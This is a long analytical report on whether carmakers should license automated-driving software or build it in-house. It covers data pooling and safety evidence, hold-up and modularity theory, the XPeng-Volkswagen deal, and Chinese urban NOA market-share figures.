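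Differences in cameras may be harder to deal with than differences in brakes. For *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026), Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, several of them engineers at Porsche, rendered the same simulated scenes through 14 camera layouts, on vehicles from a sports car to a fire engine. They trained object-detection models on one layout and tested them on others. Switching the layout alone changed performance substantially.

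The Porsche team also found a way to predict how poorly a model will transfer between two camera layouts. They match the cameras in one layout with those in the other, add up the differences in position, direction and field of view, and add a penalty if one car has more cameras. The larger the total, the worse a model tends to transfer. A supplier could use such a measure to decide which brands' recordings to combine, or to persuade its customers to mount their cameras in similar places. In-house systems have an advantage here because a carmaker can put the same cameras in every car it sells.

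Software might eventually remove much of this advantage. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Waymo, converts video from dashcams, phones and other companies' cars into the camera and lidar data that a target vehicle would have recorded. Its main proposed use is testing, where an imperfect conversion could mislead engineers about how the real sensors would perform.

### Miles as proof of safety

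Pooling could also help a supplier prove that its system is safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. America's road death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

If a system causes F deaths per mile on average, the probability of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−Fn). To be 95% confident that the system is at least as safe as human drivers, a tester must drive it without a death for so many miles that a system with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. With F set to the human death rate, Fn must be about 3, so the test takes 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If one death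 occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a comparable test for them takes only about 4 million miles.

If ten brands using the same system have each driven 27.5 million miles without a death, each brand's own data can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a death rate more than ten times the human one. Their combined 275 million miles can rule out any rate above the human one. A small brand that licenses the system could therefore cite a safety record that would take it decades to build alone.

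Pooling driving data works only if the miles are evidence about the same thing. Over-the-air updates can undermine this, because a new version of the software may fail in situations that the old one handled. At Level 2, the driver supervises the system and deserves part of the credit for a mile without a death, so hundreds of millions of such miles don't show that the system could safely drive alone.

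Whether miles driven in one model are evidence about another depends on the kind of failure. If the software overlooks an overturned lorry, it will probably do so in any car with similar cameras, so a long record in one car is good evidence of how often the other will make such mistakes. Stopping distance depends on weight, tyres and brakes, so engineers need to test it in each model, although they can do this on a track in a few days.

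A carmaker could handle the uncertainty by counting each mile from another car model as a fraction of a mile. If each outside mile counted as half, a carmaker with 25 million miles of its own and 500 million from other brands would reach 275 million. But that fraction is hard to justify. Oh and Park's unadapted model scored above 80 in one car and 19 in others, which shows that the right fraction can be close to zero. The carmaker would also have to meet regulators' rules on reusing evidence.

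### A single carmaker with enough data

Pooling favours suppliers only if the pool is larger than a carmaker's own fleet. Tesla has nearly 3.2 million cars in the United States, more than most pools. Momenta added about 321,000 cars in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would take five years to add as many as Tesla's US fleet. Wayve has signed three production deals for consumer cars in nine months, according to Musa, but most of those cars aren't on sale yet, so its pool of customer data is still mostly planned. Teslas also have fairly similar cameras, so the company avoids much of the work of combining data from different layouts.

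But the scaling laws that weaken the case for pooling also reduce Tesla's advantage. With 3.2 times as much data as a pool of one million cars, Tesla would have about 11% less error if b = 0.1, and Nvidia's results suggest a smaller gap once both datasets are large. The number of cars is also a poor guide to the amount of useful data, since engineers can store and train on only a small part of what the cameras capture.

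Data matters, but a large fleet is neither necessary nor sufficient for driving without supervision. Waymo runs robotaxis without millions of customers' cars, helped by more sensors than Tesla uses. The 447,000 hours in its study covered 5.6 million miles, which the American Tesla fleet would cover in about an hour and a half if each car drove 30 miles a day.

Carmakers with small fleets, or with few cars that can record and upload data, have the most to gain from a pool. Many of them couldn't afford an in-house system anyway.

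### Simulation in place of road data

Simulation could reduce the need for road data further. A carmaker that has recorded one near miss with a cyclist can generate thousands of variations with different speeds, weather and traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that extra simulated training data raised its end-to-end model's score on a widely used benchmark to 95.3, just above the 94.8 of the human drivers in the recordings. The extra data also gave the best results in a closed-loop simulator that the model hadn't trained on.

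Simulators also have to learn from real driving, but perhaps not much of it. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes a model that generates driving video, which is one way to build a realistic simulator. Training repeatedly on the same 5,500 hours worked about as well as training on new recordings, and the amount of data wasn't yet limiting the model. A mid-sized carmaker could collect 5,500 hours with ten test cars in a few months. However, besides realistic video, a simulator needs cyclists and drivers that react as real ones would, and it won't include rare events that nobody has recorded or thought of.

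Simulation narrows the supplier's lead in data, so more of the competition depends on computing power and engineers. It doesn't give carmakers an advantage, because suppliers can use the same techniques. Simulation is less useful for proving safety, because a simulated mile counts as evidence only if the tester can show that the simulator matches the road.

### Who may use the recordings

A supplier can pool only the data its contracts allow it to use. The carmaker sells the car and usually runs the data connection, so it can withhold the recordings or attach conditions. For example, it might let the supplier use them to improve the version in the carmaker's own cars, but not the model that rivals license. The contract also has to cover what happens to the data when the relationship ends. The supplier can delete a former customer's video files, but removing what the model learned from them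 generally means retraining it.

Large carmakers have the least reason to agree to pool their data. Suppose one carmaker supplies half the data in a pool and another supplies 5%. At b = 0.1, joining cuts the large carmaker's error by about 7% compared with using its data alone, and the small one's by about 26%. Because its competitors would gain more than it does, the large carmaker could reasonably ask for a lower licence fee. It could also refuse to join and keep its data as the start of an in-house system, which would fit with its other reasons for wanting control.

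The pool would still be useful if a carmaker refused to share its data. On the same assumption, losing half the data raises the error for everyone else by about 7%. The supplier could also replace some of the missing data by paying for recordings, as Bosch and Cariad did when they put equipment into logistics firms' vehicles, or by converting dashcam footage with a method like Waymo's. Federated learning is a compromise in which each carmaker trains the model on its own servers and sends the supplier only the resulting changes to the model. The video stays with the carmaker, but its rivals still benefit from it, so a carmaker that objects to helping competitors would have to forbid this too.

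## Why carmakers keep the software in their own hands

On cost alone, most carmakers should license a driving system, and pooled data is another, smaller reason to do so. Yet Tesla, Rivian, Ford and several Chinese brands want to write their own. Economists call this choice "make or buy" and have several theories about when a company should do each.

### Hold-up

Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, argued that companies tend to make things themselves when buying them would leave them at a supplier's mercy. Before a carmaker signs a contract for a driving system, several suppliers compete for the business. Afterwards, the carmaker designs its wiring, camera positions and computer around the winner's system and spends months testing the result. Much of this work would be useless with another system. Because switching has become expensive, the supplier can then demand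 more money or neglect the carmaker's requests, a problem economists call hold-up.

The cost of switching limits how much a supplier can raise its fee. If switching would cost the carmaker S, a rival charges the original fee, and the carmaker still has n cars to build with the system, the supplier can add up to S/n per car before the carmaker would save money by leaving. If S is $200 million, the integration cost in the earlier break-even example, and 500,000 cars remain, the limit is $400 a car, which is more than Momenta's whole estimated fee of $280. With 2 million cars remaining, the limit is $100. Small carmakers are therefore the most exposed to hold-up, and they are also the least able to afford developing their own system.

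A contract can fix the fee in advance, but nobody signing in 2026 can specify how an update in 2031 should handle a traffic law that doesn't exist yet. The carmaker and its supplier will have to bargain over that later. Brakes rarely raise this problem, because nobody redesigns them after the sale. The problem is hardest to solve for cars already on the road, because a carmaker can choose a new supplier for its next model but usually can't put a different driving system in cars it has already sold.

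Williamson's theory therefore predicts that carmakers will develop driving systems themselves, or at least buy a stake in the supplier. The evidence for the theory is less solid than its fame suggests. The textbook example is General Motors' 1926 purchase of Fisher Body, which made its car bodies. Some economists believe GM bought the company to escape hold-up, while others deny that any hold-up took place. *Revisiting Disruption* (MacDuffie, Jacobides and Tae, 2024), a study of how new technology changes the car industry, calls this evidence "still contested".

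Suppliers are vulnerable too, because they adapt their system to a new model before they earn any licence fees from it, often without a promise of how many cars the carmaker will build. Carmakers may also press for lower prices once production starts. A carmaker can also protect itself by using two suppliers. In-house development can create hold-up as well, since a group's brands may have to wait for its software division even when the software is late.

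### Modules and integration

A module is a part that engineers can redesign without changing the rest of the product, because a fixed interface defines how the two connect. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School argued in 2000 that modules are valuable because a buyer can try several versions and keep the best.

Suppose the quality of driving systems varies from project to project along a bell curve. The best of four independent projects will, on average, be about one standard deviation better than a typical one. A carmaker that chooses among four suppliers can get the best of four, while one with a single in-house team gets only one attempt. If the carmaker could choose the best version of each of four equal, independent modules, the expected gain would double. End-to-end models mostly rule this out because they can't be split into modules. Choosing the best whole system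 still requires the carmaker to tell which one is best, which is difficult when the most important failures are rare.

Clayton Christensen, also of Harvard, argued that integrated companies win while a product isn't yet good enough for its customers, because engineers have to adjust all its parts together to get the most out of it. Once the product is more than good enough and the interfaces between its parts have settled, he argued, specialists that make single modules win because they are faster and cheaper.

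It is too early for modules by both of Christensen's criteria. In a Chinese survey reported in Gasgoo's *Who Calls the Shots on Future Smart Driving?*, 65% of users wanted advanced driver assistance but only 20% trusted it. The interfaces have not settled either. *Software-Defined Vehicle Ecosystems in Transformation* (Hietala, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies and found that software architectures still typically differ from one manufacturer to the next. Shared standards are emerging, including the open-source project S-CORE, which aims to give carmakers a common base for the software that customers never notice.

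But Christensen's theory doesn't determine which company should integrate the parts. A supplier that delivers the chip and the software already working together may do it just as well as a carmaker. The system must still be connected to the car, but Wayve's quick work on the Fiat and the Maserati suggests that this is already manageable, at least for a demonstration.

### Why carmakers kept control and computer makers didn't

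A company that buys in its most important parts can lose value to its suppliers, and carmakers have a famous example in IBM. It launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft and a processor from Intel. According to *How to Drive Value Your Way* (Jacobides and MacDuffie, 2013), most of the value in the industry moved within a few years from the companies that assembled computers to those two suppliers.

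In the late 1990s several carmakers, led by Chrysler, Fiat, Ford and Hyundai, nevertheless tried to copy the computer industry by having suppliers design and deliver whole modules, such as seats, instrument panels and front ends. They wanted to sell off factories and invest in services for customers. Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015), in *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs*, followed the attempt from 1997 to 2007, using interviews that researchers conducted in seven countries, mostly while it was happening. By the mid-2000s the carmakers still outsourced a great deal, but they had largely abandoned modularity and taken back strategic control.

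IBM and its competitors never managed such a reversal. Jacobides and colleagues attribute the difference to several features of the car industry. Each carmaker kept its own designs for components, so a supplier couldn't sell one standard module to all of them. Carmakers also combined the parts into a working vehicle, guaranteed its quality under their own brand and bore the legal liability. They controlled the customer's experience, and cars changed slowly enough that they had time to correct mistakes.

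The episode also exposes a weakness in Williamson's theory. Carmakers outsourced under the very conditions where it predicts they wouldn't, and some of their own executives warned of the danger. The theory was better at predicting where the industry would end up than what companies would try first.

If the same pattern holds for driving systems, a carmaker can license one and remain in charge, as it does when it buys seats. But a licensed driving system lacks some of the features that protected carmakers last time. The supplier sells largely the same system to several brands, changes it every few months, and may understand its failures better than the carmaker does.

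MacDuffie and colleagues still expect established carmakers to keep their position, partly because cars are heavy, dangerous and closely regulated. They concede that big technology companies already play a larger part in connected and automated driving than in electric cars. However, their interviewees were overwhelmingly American and European, and much of the licensing so far has happened in China.

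Carmakers have already lost some control over the dashboard. *In-house software development for software-defined vehicles* (Szalavetz, 2024) examined the software strategies of six large carmakers and the wider industry. Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen were among those that invested in their own infotainment or navigation software, in part to stop technology companies from controlling access to digital services. Most carmakers eventually gave in and worked with Apple and Google because customers insisted on the interface they knew from their phones. Buyers don't yet demand a particular driving system in the same way, since few have used one elsewhere before they choose a car.

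### Brand, chassis and chips

Carmakers most often say they keep driving software in-house because it helps define the brand. Chris Ahn, a consultant at Deloitte, told Business Insider that people probably buy Fords for different reasons than they buy Mercedes, so each company has to work out what driver assistance should mean for its own customers. A pickup owner may want a system that handles a trailer well, while the owner of a luxury saloon may care more about a smooth ride.

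Wang Xianbin of the Gasgoo Automotive Research Institute, by contrast, argues that driving systems will all become similar because they all have to be safe and reliable, so carmakers should distinguish themselves through the cabin's screens, sound and voice assistants instead. He is probably right about emergencies, since no brand wants to stand out in how its cars brake for a pedestrian. Brands have more freedom to differ in how briskly their cars join a motorway, but a carmaker may not need its own system for that if the supplier lets it adjust the driving style.

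Licensing doesn't protect a carmaker's brand after a crash, either. In January 2026 an Avatr 07 crashed into 15 vehicles in the Chinese city of Nanning. According to Gasgoo, people online immediately asked whether the "Avatr driver assistance system" had malfunctioned, although Huawei supplies it. Ten days later the police found the driver fully at fault, and data from the car showed that the system hadn't been active. A carmaker that will be blamed for its supplier's software has good reason to want to understand it.

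A second argument for in-house development is that software works best when engineers design it together with the chip and the chassis. Rivian, which makes electric pickups and SUVs, has taken this approach furthest among the newer American brands. It is designing its own chip for its automated-driving computer. Its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, suggested in December 2025 that Rivian might one day run robotaxis. A company that designs a chip for one driving model can leave out circuits the model doesn't need and match the memory to the model's size, which can save power and money in every car.

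Rivian's difficulty is volume, since it delivered only about 50,000 vehicles in 2024. At that rate it would need 28 years to reach 1.4 million cars, the point at which a $750 million Level 2 system costs the same as licensing one for $500 per car. This calculation leaves out the cost of the chip. Rivian's decision therefore makes financial sense only if it expects to grow enormously, charge customers more for the system or sell the technology to others.

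Ford plans to offer eyes-off (Level 3) driving by 2028 with software developed in-house, but like other established carmakers, it isn't designing custom chips, Business Insider reports. Ford expects a 30% cost saving and also wants more control over how the software fits into the car and when customers get it. It sells more than 4 million vehicles a year, so unlike Rivian, it could plausibly spread the cost. However, in-house development is harder to justify for Level 3 than for Level 2.

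### Updates, subscriptions and data

A carmaker that owns its code can send out a correction as soon as it has tested one, while a carmaker with a licensed system has to ask the supplier, whose engineers may be busy with a request from a bigger customer. That is a disadvantage of licensing, but many carmakers have been slow even with their own software. Szalavetz describes in-house projects that ran late and over budget, and software problems that delayed new models or led to recalls. Gasgoo presents faster improvement as a reason to outsource. A carmaker that licenses its system could also write a deadline for urgent safety fixes into the contract.

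Carmakers also want to sell subscriptions, hoping that drivers will go on paying for software long after they buy the car. Szalavetz collected some of their forecasts for 2030: GM expected an extra $20 billion to $25 billion a year from software, Stellantis expected $22.5 billion, and Volvo Cars expected software and digital services to bring in half its revenue. These forecasts covered far more than driving systems, and carmakers were already missing their software revenue goals when she wrote.

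Tesla shows that many people will pay for driver assistance. It reported 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, its Level 2 system, in October 2026. But that total is a poor guide to monthly revenue because it includes customers who paid once, upfront, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*.

A carmaker can also sell subscriptions to a licensed system. Suppose it charges $50 a month and one buyer in four subscribes for five years. That brings in an average of $750 per car sold, or $470 after a licence fee of $280 on every car, before other costs. If the supplier later raised its fee by $400, the limit in the earlier hold-up example, only $70 would be left. Subscription income is therefore a reason to avoid depending on one supplier, but it justifies in-house development only if the carmaker has no cheaper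 way to do that.

Much the same applies to customer data, which has uses besides training. Stellantis, for example, has set up a business unit to sell data services. A carmaker that licenses its driving software can still sell such services if the contract leaves it the data rights.

Even a carmaker that licenses all its automated-driving software needs some software engineers of its own to judge competing systems, fit the chosen one into the car and notice when an update makes it worse. Having them also strengthens the carmaker's position in negotiations, because a threat to switch suppliers is more believable from a company with the engineers to do it.

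### SAIC and the "soul" of the car

The best-known argument for keeping control of the software came from Chen Hong, then chairman of SAIC Motor, a state-owned carmaker in Shanghai and the Chinese partner of Volkswagen and GM. At a 2021 shareholders' meeting, someone asked Chen whether SAIC would work with Huawei on automated driving. He replied that if Huawei supplied the whole system, it would become the soul and SAIC merely the body, and that SAIC had to keep its soul in its own hands. People in the Chinese car industry have used the word "soul" in arguments about the issue ever since.

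SAIC had invested in Momenta a few months earlier, so Chen can't have meant that the company would write everything itself. SAIC has since become one of Momenta's closest partners, and SAIC's joint venture with GM launched the first car with Momenta's R6 driving model, the Buick Zhijing L7. In 2025, after a year in which its sales fell by about a fifth, SAIC also launched a new brand with Huawei, Shangjie, whose cars use Huawei's driving system.

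Chen's worry made more sense for Huawei than for Momenta. In its closest partnerships, Huawei helps define the car and then sell it, whereas Momenta is a conventional supplier to many brands. SAIC seems to have limited the risk by confining Huawei's deepest involvement to a separate brand. SAIC's change of course also shows that a carmaker can quickly change its mind about control when sales fall.

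### Tesla's offer to license Full Self-Driving

Elon Musk has been offering Tesla's system to other carmakers for years. *XPeng shops its self-driving tech to automakers* (Lambert, 2026) traces the offers back to 2021, when Musk mentioned preliminary discussions with other companies. In 2023, after Ford agreed to use Tesla's charging network, Musk said Tesla would be happy to license its technology. In April 2024 he said it was in talks with one major carmaker. None of these offers had led to a signed licence by September 2026.

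In November 2025 Musk wrote that it was "crazy" that established carmakers didn't want Tesla's automated-driving system. He complained that the few that got in touch wanted only a tiny programme in five years' time, with "unworkable requirements" that he didn't specify.

Carmakers probably have reasons besides doubts about quality for not licensing Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells carmakers tools to develop their own systems, has called it "completely world-class". But a carmaker that licenses it would probably also have to accept Tesla's choice of sensors, and many want radar or lidar. Cheaper development tools, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo, also give carmakers an alternative.

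Hold-up is a bigger worry when the supplier is also a rival. Tesla might gain if Nissan sold fewer cars, whereas Wayve would not. As a supplier, Tesla could release improvements to the buyers of its own cars first, and it would learn about its rivals' new models long before they went on sale. A carmaker that doesn't yet know how a supplier will behave can sensibly start with a small programme, of the kind Musk found pointless.

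### XPeng's sale to Volkswagen

Rivalry can't be the whole explanation either, because Volkswagen buys driving technology from XPeng, a Chinese electric-car maker. The partnership began in July 2023, when Volkswagen paid about $700 million for 4.99% of XPeng. Their first joint car, an electric SUV called the ID.UNYX 08, went into mass production in March 2026 with XPeng's driving system, cockpit software and Turing chips. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Xpeng plans to offer tech solutions to foreign automakers* (2026) puts the development time at 24 months, evidently not counting the first months after the share purchase.

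Volkswagen and XPeng are now also developing an electronic architecture, the network of computers and wiring that connects a car's functions. Volkswagen will use it in petrol and hybrid cars in China as well as electric ones, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG showcases multiple latest vehicle models, AI ecosystem at IAA MOBILITY 2025*. In February 2026, XPeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, named Volkswagen as the launch customer for XPeng's second-generation driving model, according to Gasgoo's *Volkswagen to Be Launch Customer for XPENG's Second-Generation VLA Model*. VLA stands for "vision-language-action", a type of model that links camera images to language and to driving decisions.

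Several differences may explain why XPeng found a customer and Tesla didn't. XPeng is much smaller than Volkswagen, so it is less of a threat, and the deal covers cars for China, where Volkswagen needed to catch up quickly. Volkswagen also got benefits beyond the licence. Volkswagen Group says that the two companies buy some parts jointly, and that this and new design methods will cut development time by more than 30%. Volkswagen's shareholding in XPeng also gives it a small part of any profit XPeng makes from the arrangement. This is close to the kind of deal that, under Williamson's theory, would suit a carmaker that doesn't want to develop everything itself.

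XPeng benefits because engineering services are far more profitable than cars. In the second quarter of 2026, its services and other businesses had a gross margin of 75.1%, compared with 12.1% for vehicles. Reuters reports that XPeng's management credited the rise in services revenue mainly to work for Volkswagen, along with higher sales of parts and accessories.

Relying on one big customer hurt XPeng in the third quarter. Volkswagen pays some of the money when XPeng completes a milestone, and no milestone that quarter was as large as the one in the second. Partly for this reason, XPeng's overall gross margin fell from 20.7% to 18.9%, even though it made more on each car, according to 孙 (2026), in *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用*.

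Services and other non-vehicle businesses brought in RMB2.65 billion in the third quarter, according to 北京商报's *小鹏营收交付双增 盈利仍待规模兑现* (2026), equal to 11% of XPeng's revenue. The reported margins imply that these businesses earned roughly RMB1.75 billion in gross profit, or 38% of the company's total. That would cover about 60% of XPeng's research and development spending in the quarter, which *XPENG posts record Q3 revenue and vehicle deliveries* (Monika, 2026) puts at RMB2.85 billion. Volkswagen must account for only part of the RMB1.75 billion, because the segment also includes parts and accessories. XPeng still made a net loss of RMB870 million.

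XPeng now wants more customers. In October 2026 it presented XPENG AI Engineering, a business that offers other companies XPeng's vehicle platforms, chips and foundation model, according to TechNode's *XPENG opens vehicle platforms, chips and engineering tools to global partners* (2026). One of Reuters' two sources said some potential partners had shown interest by September, but neither source named any.

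XPeng's driving system is in-house in XPeng's own cars but closer to a licensed system in Volkswagen's ID.UNYX 08. Volkswagen contributes vehicle engineering and testing, while XPeng supplies the driving software, and a 4.99% stake in XPeng doesn't give Volkswagen control over it.

Selling the system lets XPeng keep control of the software in its own cars while other companies help pay for it, which lowers the number of cars it has to sell to break even. But its engineers also have to support cars they didn't design, and the carmakers that buy the system will want assurance that XPeng isn't saving the best version for itself. Making Volkswagen the launch customer for a new model was a good way to give them that assurance.

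Besides XPeng's system, Volkswagen has Carizon's in China and has reportedly chosen Wayve's software elsewhere, so it can compare XPeng's work with theirs and switch if XPeng's terms get worse. Smaller carmakers would find it harder to pay for so many alternatives. If one of them bought XPeng's driving system without also buying a stake in the company, that would be stronger evidence that carmakers are willing to depend on a competitor.

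## What sales, deals and road tests show so far

China is the best place to test these arguments against sales, because licensed and in-house urban NOA already compete there in most price classes. In Europe and North America, carmakers have promised many of their licensed city-driving systems for 2027 or later.

### Cars and brands in China

*2025 城市 NOA 汽车辅助驾驶研究报告*, by 朱, 刘 and colleagues, gives the most detailed count for 2025. It found 3.129 million new cars with urban NOA from January to November, or 15.1% of all passenger cars registered. That share was 5.6 percentage points higher than in 2024. The count comes from a research institute owned by the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers. The association presented it on 14 January 2026, according to 环球网's *中汽协2025城市NOA报告发布* (2026).

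| Source of the system | Brands | Cars | Share of cars | Cars per brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 19 | 2.451 million | 78.3% | 129,000 |
| Supplier | 29 | 679,000 | 21.7% | 23,000 |

More brands used a supplier, but in-house systems went into 3.6 times as many cars. The two groups seem to overlap. They add up to 48 brands, but 朱 and colleagues put the 29 that used a supplier at 64.4% of all brands with urban NOA, which implies a total of 45. Presumably three brands sell some cars with their own system and others with a supplier's.

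The gap in cars per brand doesn't prove that buyers prefer in-house systems. The in-house group consists mainly of newer companies such as Tesla, Xiaomi, Li Auto, XPeng and NIO, which sell a few popular models and made driving software a selling point early on. Suppliers' customers are mostly older brands. Foreign and joint-venture brands had urban NOA in 8.3% of the cars they sold, compared with 18.7% for Chinese brands. Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi, Cadillac, Buick and Toyota all offer urban NOA in China with help from Chinese suppliers, but someone who buys a Toyota with Momenta's software probably chose the brand before considering the software.

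### What Momenta has 65% of

Momenta's often-cited market share of about 65% comes from China Insights Consultancy (CIC) and covers March 2025 to February 2026. Huawei came second with 18%, according to ChinaEVHome's *CIC Bluebook*.

Among China's urban NOA cars that use an independent supplier's system, about two-thirds use Momenta's, according to CIC. DoNews explains that this figure leaves out every in-house system, the cars that Huawei develops and sells jointly with carmakers, and Horizon Robotics' combined packages of chips and software. When CIC also counts independent suppliers' highway systems, Momenta's share falls to 27.4%, presumably because highway NOA is easier to develop and more companies sell it.

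| Market | Momenta's share |
|---|---|
| Urban NOA from independent suppliers (CIC) | 65% |
| Urban NOA from all suppliers, January to November 2025 (association) | 61% |
| Highway and urban NOA from independent suppliers (CIC) | 27.4% |
| All urban NOA, including in-house, January to November 2025 | 13% |

The last row divides the 414,400 cars that the association credits to Momenta by the total of 3.129 million. It is the best of the four rows for judging whether licensed systems are beating in-house ones, since the others mostly compare Momenta with other suppliers.

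### Where Huawei's cars belong

Huawei sells its driving system in two ways. Under "Huawei Inside", or HI, it supplies the system to brands such as Avatr and Voyah, which remain in charge of designing and selling their cars. In the Harmony Intelligent Mobility Alliance, it also helps carmakers design and sell cars under joint brands such as Aito and Luxeed.

朱 and colleagues counted 134,100 HI cars as supplier cars but put the alliance in the in-house group, alongside Tesla and NIO. By the definitions used here, the alliance's cars use licensed systems, because separate carmakers build the cars while Huawei controls the core software. Huawei also provides largely the same driving system to all of these carmakers and to its HI customers. The in-house grouping makes sense if you think of the alliance's cars as Huawei's own.

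The choice makes a large difference. *Chances slim for new NOA players* (Cao, 2026) reports that Huawei's system went into more than 976,000 cars in 2025 across both arrangements. Eleven-twelfths of that is about 895,000, or roughly 761,000 without the HI cars. If all of those had urban NOA, counting them as supplier cars would raise the suppliers' share from 21.7% to 46%.

The true figure is probably lower than 46%, because Huawei also sells simpler versions of its system and December is usually a strong month for car sales. In-house systems therefore still led in 2025, but their lead may have been much narrower than the association's 78% suggests.

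### The shift towards suppliers in 2026

The association's next figures look very different. Suppliers provided the system in 1.498 million, or 52%, of the 2.888 million new cars that had urban NOA from January to September 2026, according to 东方财富网's *报告：前三季度国内城市NOA搭载量达288.79万辆，第三方供应商占比超五成* (2026). In September alone, their share was 57.9%.

Suppliers seem to have more than doubled their share in less than a year, but much of the increase could come from a change in counting. The association may have started counting Huawei's jointly branded cars on the suppliers' side.

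Leaving Huawei out avoids this problem. In the 2025 count, the other suppliers equipped about 545,000 cars, or 17% of the total. For the first nine months of 2026, the highest figure for Huawei is 515,300 cars. Even if the suppliers' total includes all of these, the other suppliers equipped at least 982,000 cars, or 34%. So their share roughly doubled, however the association classified Huawei.

The association may also have reclassified Qianli, a supplier with close ties to the carmaker Geely, after counting its cars as in-house in 2025. Qianli equipped more than 30,000 cars in September, according to 证券时报's *中汽协数据：2026年前三季度Momenta城市NOA搭载量持续领跑*. At 30,000 cars a month, it would have equipped 270,000 in the first nine months. Subtracting those would still leave the remaining suppliers with about 25%, up from 17%. Suppliers' share therefore did rise, although the size of the increase is uncertain.

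Much of the growth comes from cheaper cars. According to the August 2026 edition of a monthly ranking by D1EV, a Chinese website about electric vehicles, 14.2% of cars priced between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000) had urban NOA in August, up from 4.7% in January. Monthly sales of cars with urban NOA in this price range grew by about 66,000, and suppliers accounted for nearly 90% of the increase. Among cars below 100,000 yuan, the share with urban NOA rose from almost nothing to 3.6%.

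This fits the economics of licensing, because the price of an inexpensive car leaves its maker little money for a large software team. In-house systems did best when urban NOA was mainly in expensive cars.

But licensed systems also do well in expensive cars, whose buyers evidently don't insist that the carmaker write the software. Among models whose main version cost more than 350,000 yuan, 667,000 cars had urban NOA in the first nine months of 2026, and 208,300 of them used Huawei's system. That 31.2% share was the largest of any supplier, according to 新浪汽车's *1—9月城市NOA渗透率突破20% 华为乾崑搭载量达到51.53万辆* (2026).

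### Conflicting rankings

The ranking of the leading suppliers is much less certain than the overall trend. Two accounts published nine days apart in late 2026 cite the association's data for the same nine months. 新浪汽车 puts Huawei first among all companies, with 515,300 of 2.782 million cars. 证券时报 puts Momenta first, with about 630,000 of 2.888 million.

The two counts measure slightly different things. Momenta's 630,000 includes "commuter NOA", a more limited version, usually for routes the car has already learned. The other count includes cars that leave the factory with the equipment installed but with the feature as an option. A car can therefore appear in the statistics even if its owner never uses urban NOA.

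The monthly figures are harder to reconcile. D1EV ranked Huawei first in August with 68,600 cars, followed by DeepRoute with 62,100 and Momenta with 61,300. For September, Securities Times (证券时报) reported almost 120,000 for Momenta. Momenta is very unlikely to have doubled its sales in a month when the whole car market was weak, so most of the difference must come from different counting methods.

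Huawei and Momenta's combined share of China's urban NOA market is probably smaller than widely claimed. Gasgoo's *Momenta Hong Kong IPO* puts it at 72.8% of the whole market in April 2026, including in-house systems, and Momenta's share at roughly 30%, which leaves Huawei with about 43%. Even in a month with only 300,000 urban NOA cars, 43% would be 129,000, more than twice Huawei's monthly average in the highest count. The 72.8% is more likely a share of a narrower market.

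Similar disagreements existed in 2025. In a white paper reported by China Daily, DeepRoute and Momenta tied for first among suppliers that October, with 30,000 to 35,000 cars each. DeepRoute had been much smaller earlier in the year. In D1EV's count of all companies, it fell to eighth in January 2026 and climbed to second by August. Suppliers' rankings can evidently change quickly, since a few popular car models are enough to move one up.

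### The forecast of 75%

CIC expects suppliers to have about 75% of China's urban NOA market by 2030, Yicai Global reports. It also expects the number of new cars with urban NOA to rise from 2.6 million in 2025 to 18.2 million, or 62% of the market. Momenta, which stood to gain most from an optimistic forecast, paid CIC to prepare the industry research for its share listing.

The forecast could still be right. If it is, suppliers will equip about 13.7 million cars in 2030, and carmakers with in-house systems will equip about 4.5 million. In-house systems would be in roughly twice as many cars as in 2025, even though their share would fall sharply. CIC's prediction is therefore mostly about whether the makers of cars that don't yet have urban NOA will license it.

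The 2026 figures support CIC on that question. Most of the additional cars will have to be cheap ones, and suppliers have won nearly all the recent growth among cars priced between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan. A plausible reason, given by Yale Zhang of the consultancy Automotive Foresight and quoted by Cao, is that most carmakers lack software expertise and a complete system requires a large research team year after year.

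BYD, which sells millions of cheap cars, is the main threat to the forecast. It develops its own system but is also one of Momenta's biggest customers, according to DoNews. If BYD moved most of its cars to either licensed or in-house systems, it could change the national split by itself. Momenta warns in its prospectus that carmakers may expand their own development.

According to a commentary on TMTPost, a Chinese technology site, large Chinese carmakers buy finished systems from companies such as Momenta so that new models can go on sale on time. Meanwhile, they expand their own software teams and test other suppliers' systems, which helps them negotiate lower prices and makes it easier to switch. If the commentary is right, some carmakers are using licensed systems only until their own are ready.

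Company forecasts deserve even more caution. In January 2026, Huawei's Jin Yuzhi expected the company's system to be in 3 million cars by the end of the year, Cao reports. The total had just passed 2 million by August, and the second million had taken 12 months. At that rate, Huawei would not reach 3 million until the summer of 2027.

### Programmes that carmakers gave up

Outside China, much of the evidence consists of projects that carmakers have closed. The two most expensive aimed at robotaxis.

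Ford put $1 billion into Argo AI, an American startup, in 2017. Volkswagen later joined with an investment worth $2.6 billion. The two closed Argo in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. GM bought Cruise in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permit. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

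Of the two, only Cruise was a defeat for in-house development. Argo was a separate company backed by two large carmakers, so it already shared its costs the way licensing is supposed to. Sharing costs wasn't enough to save it, because robotaxis brought in hardly any revenue and both carmakers lost patience at the same time.

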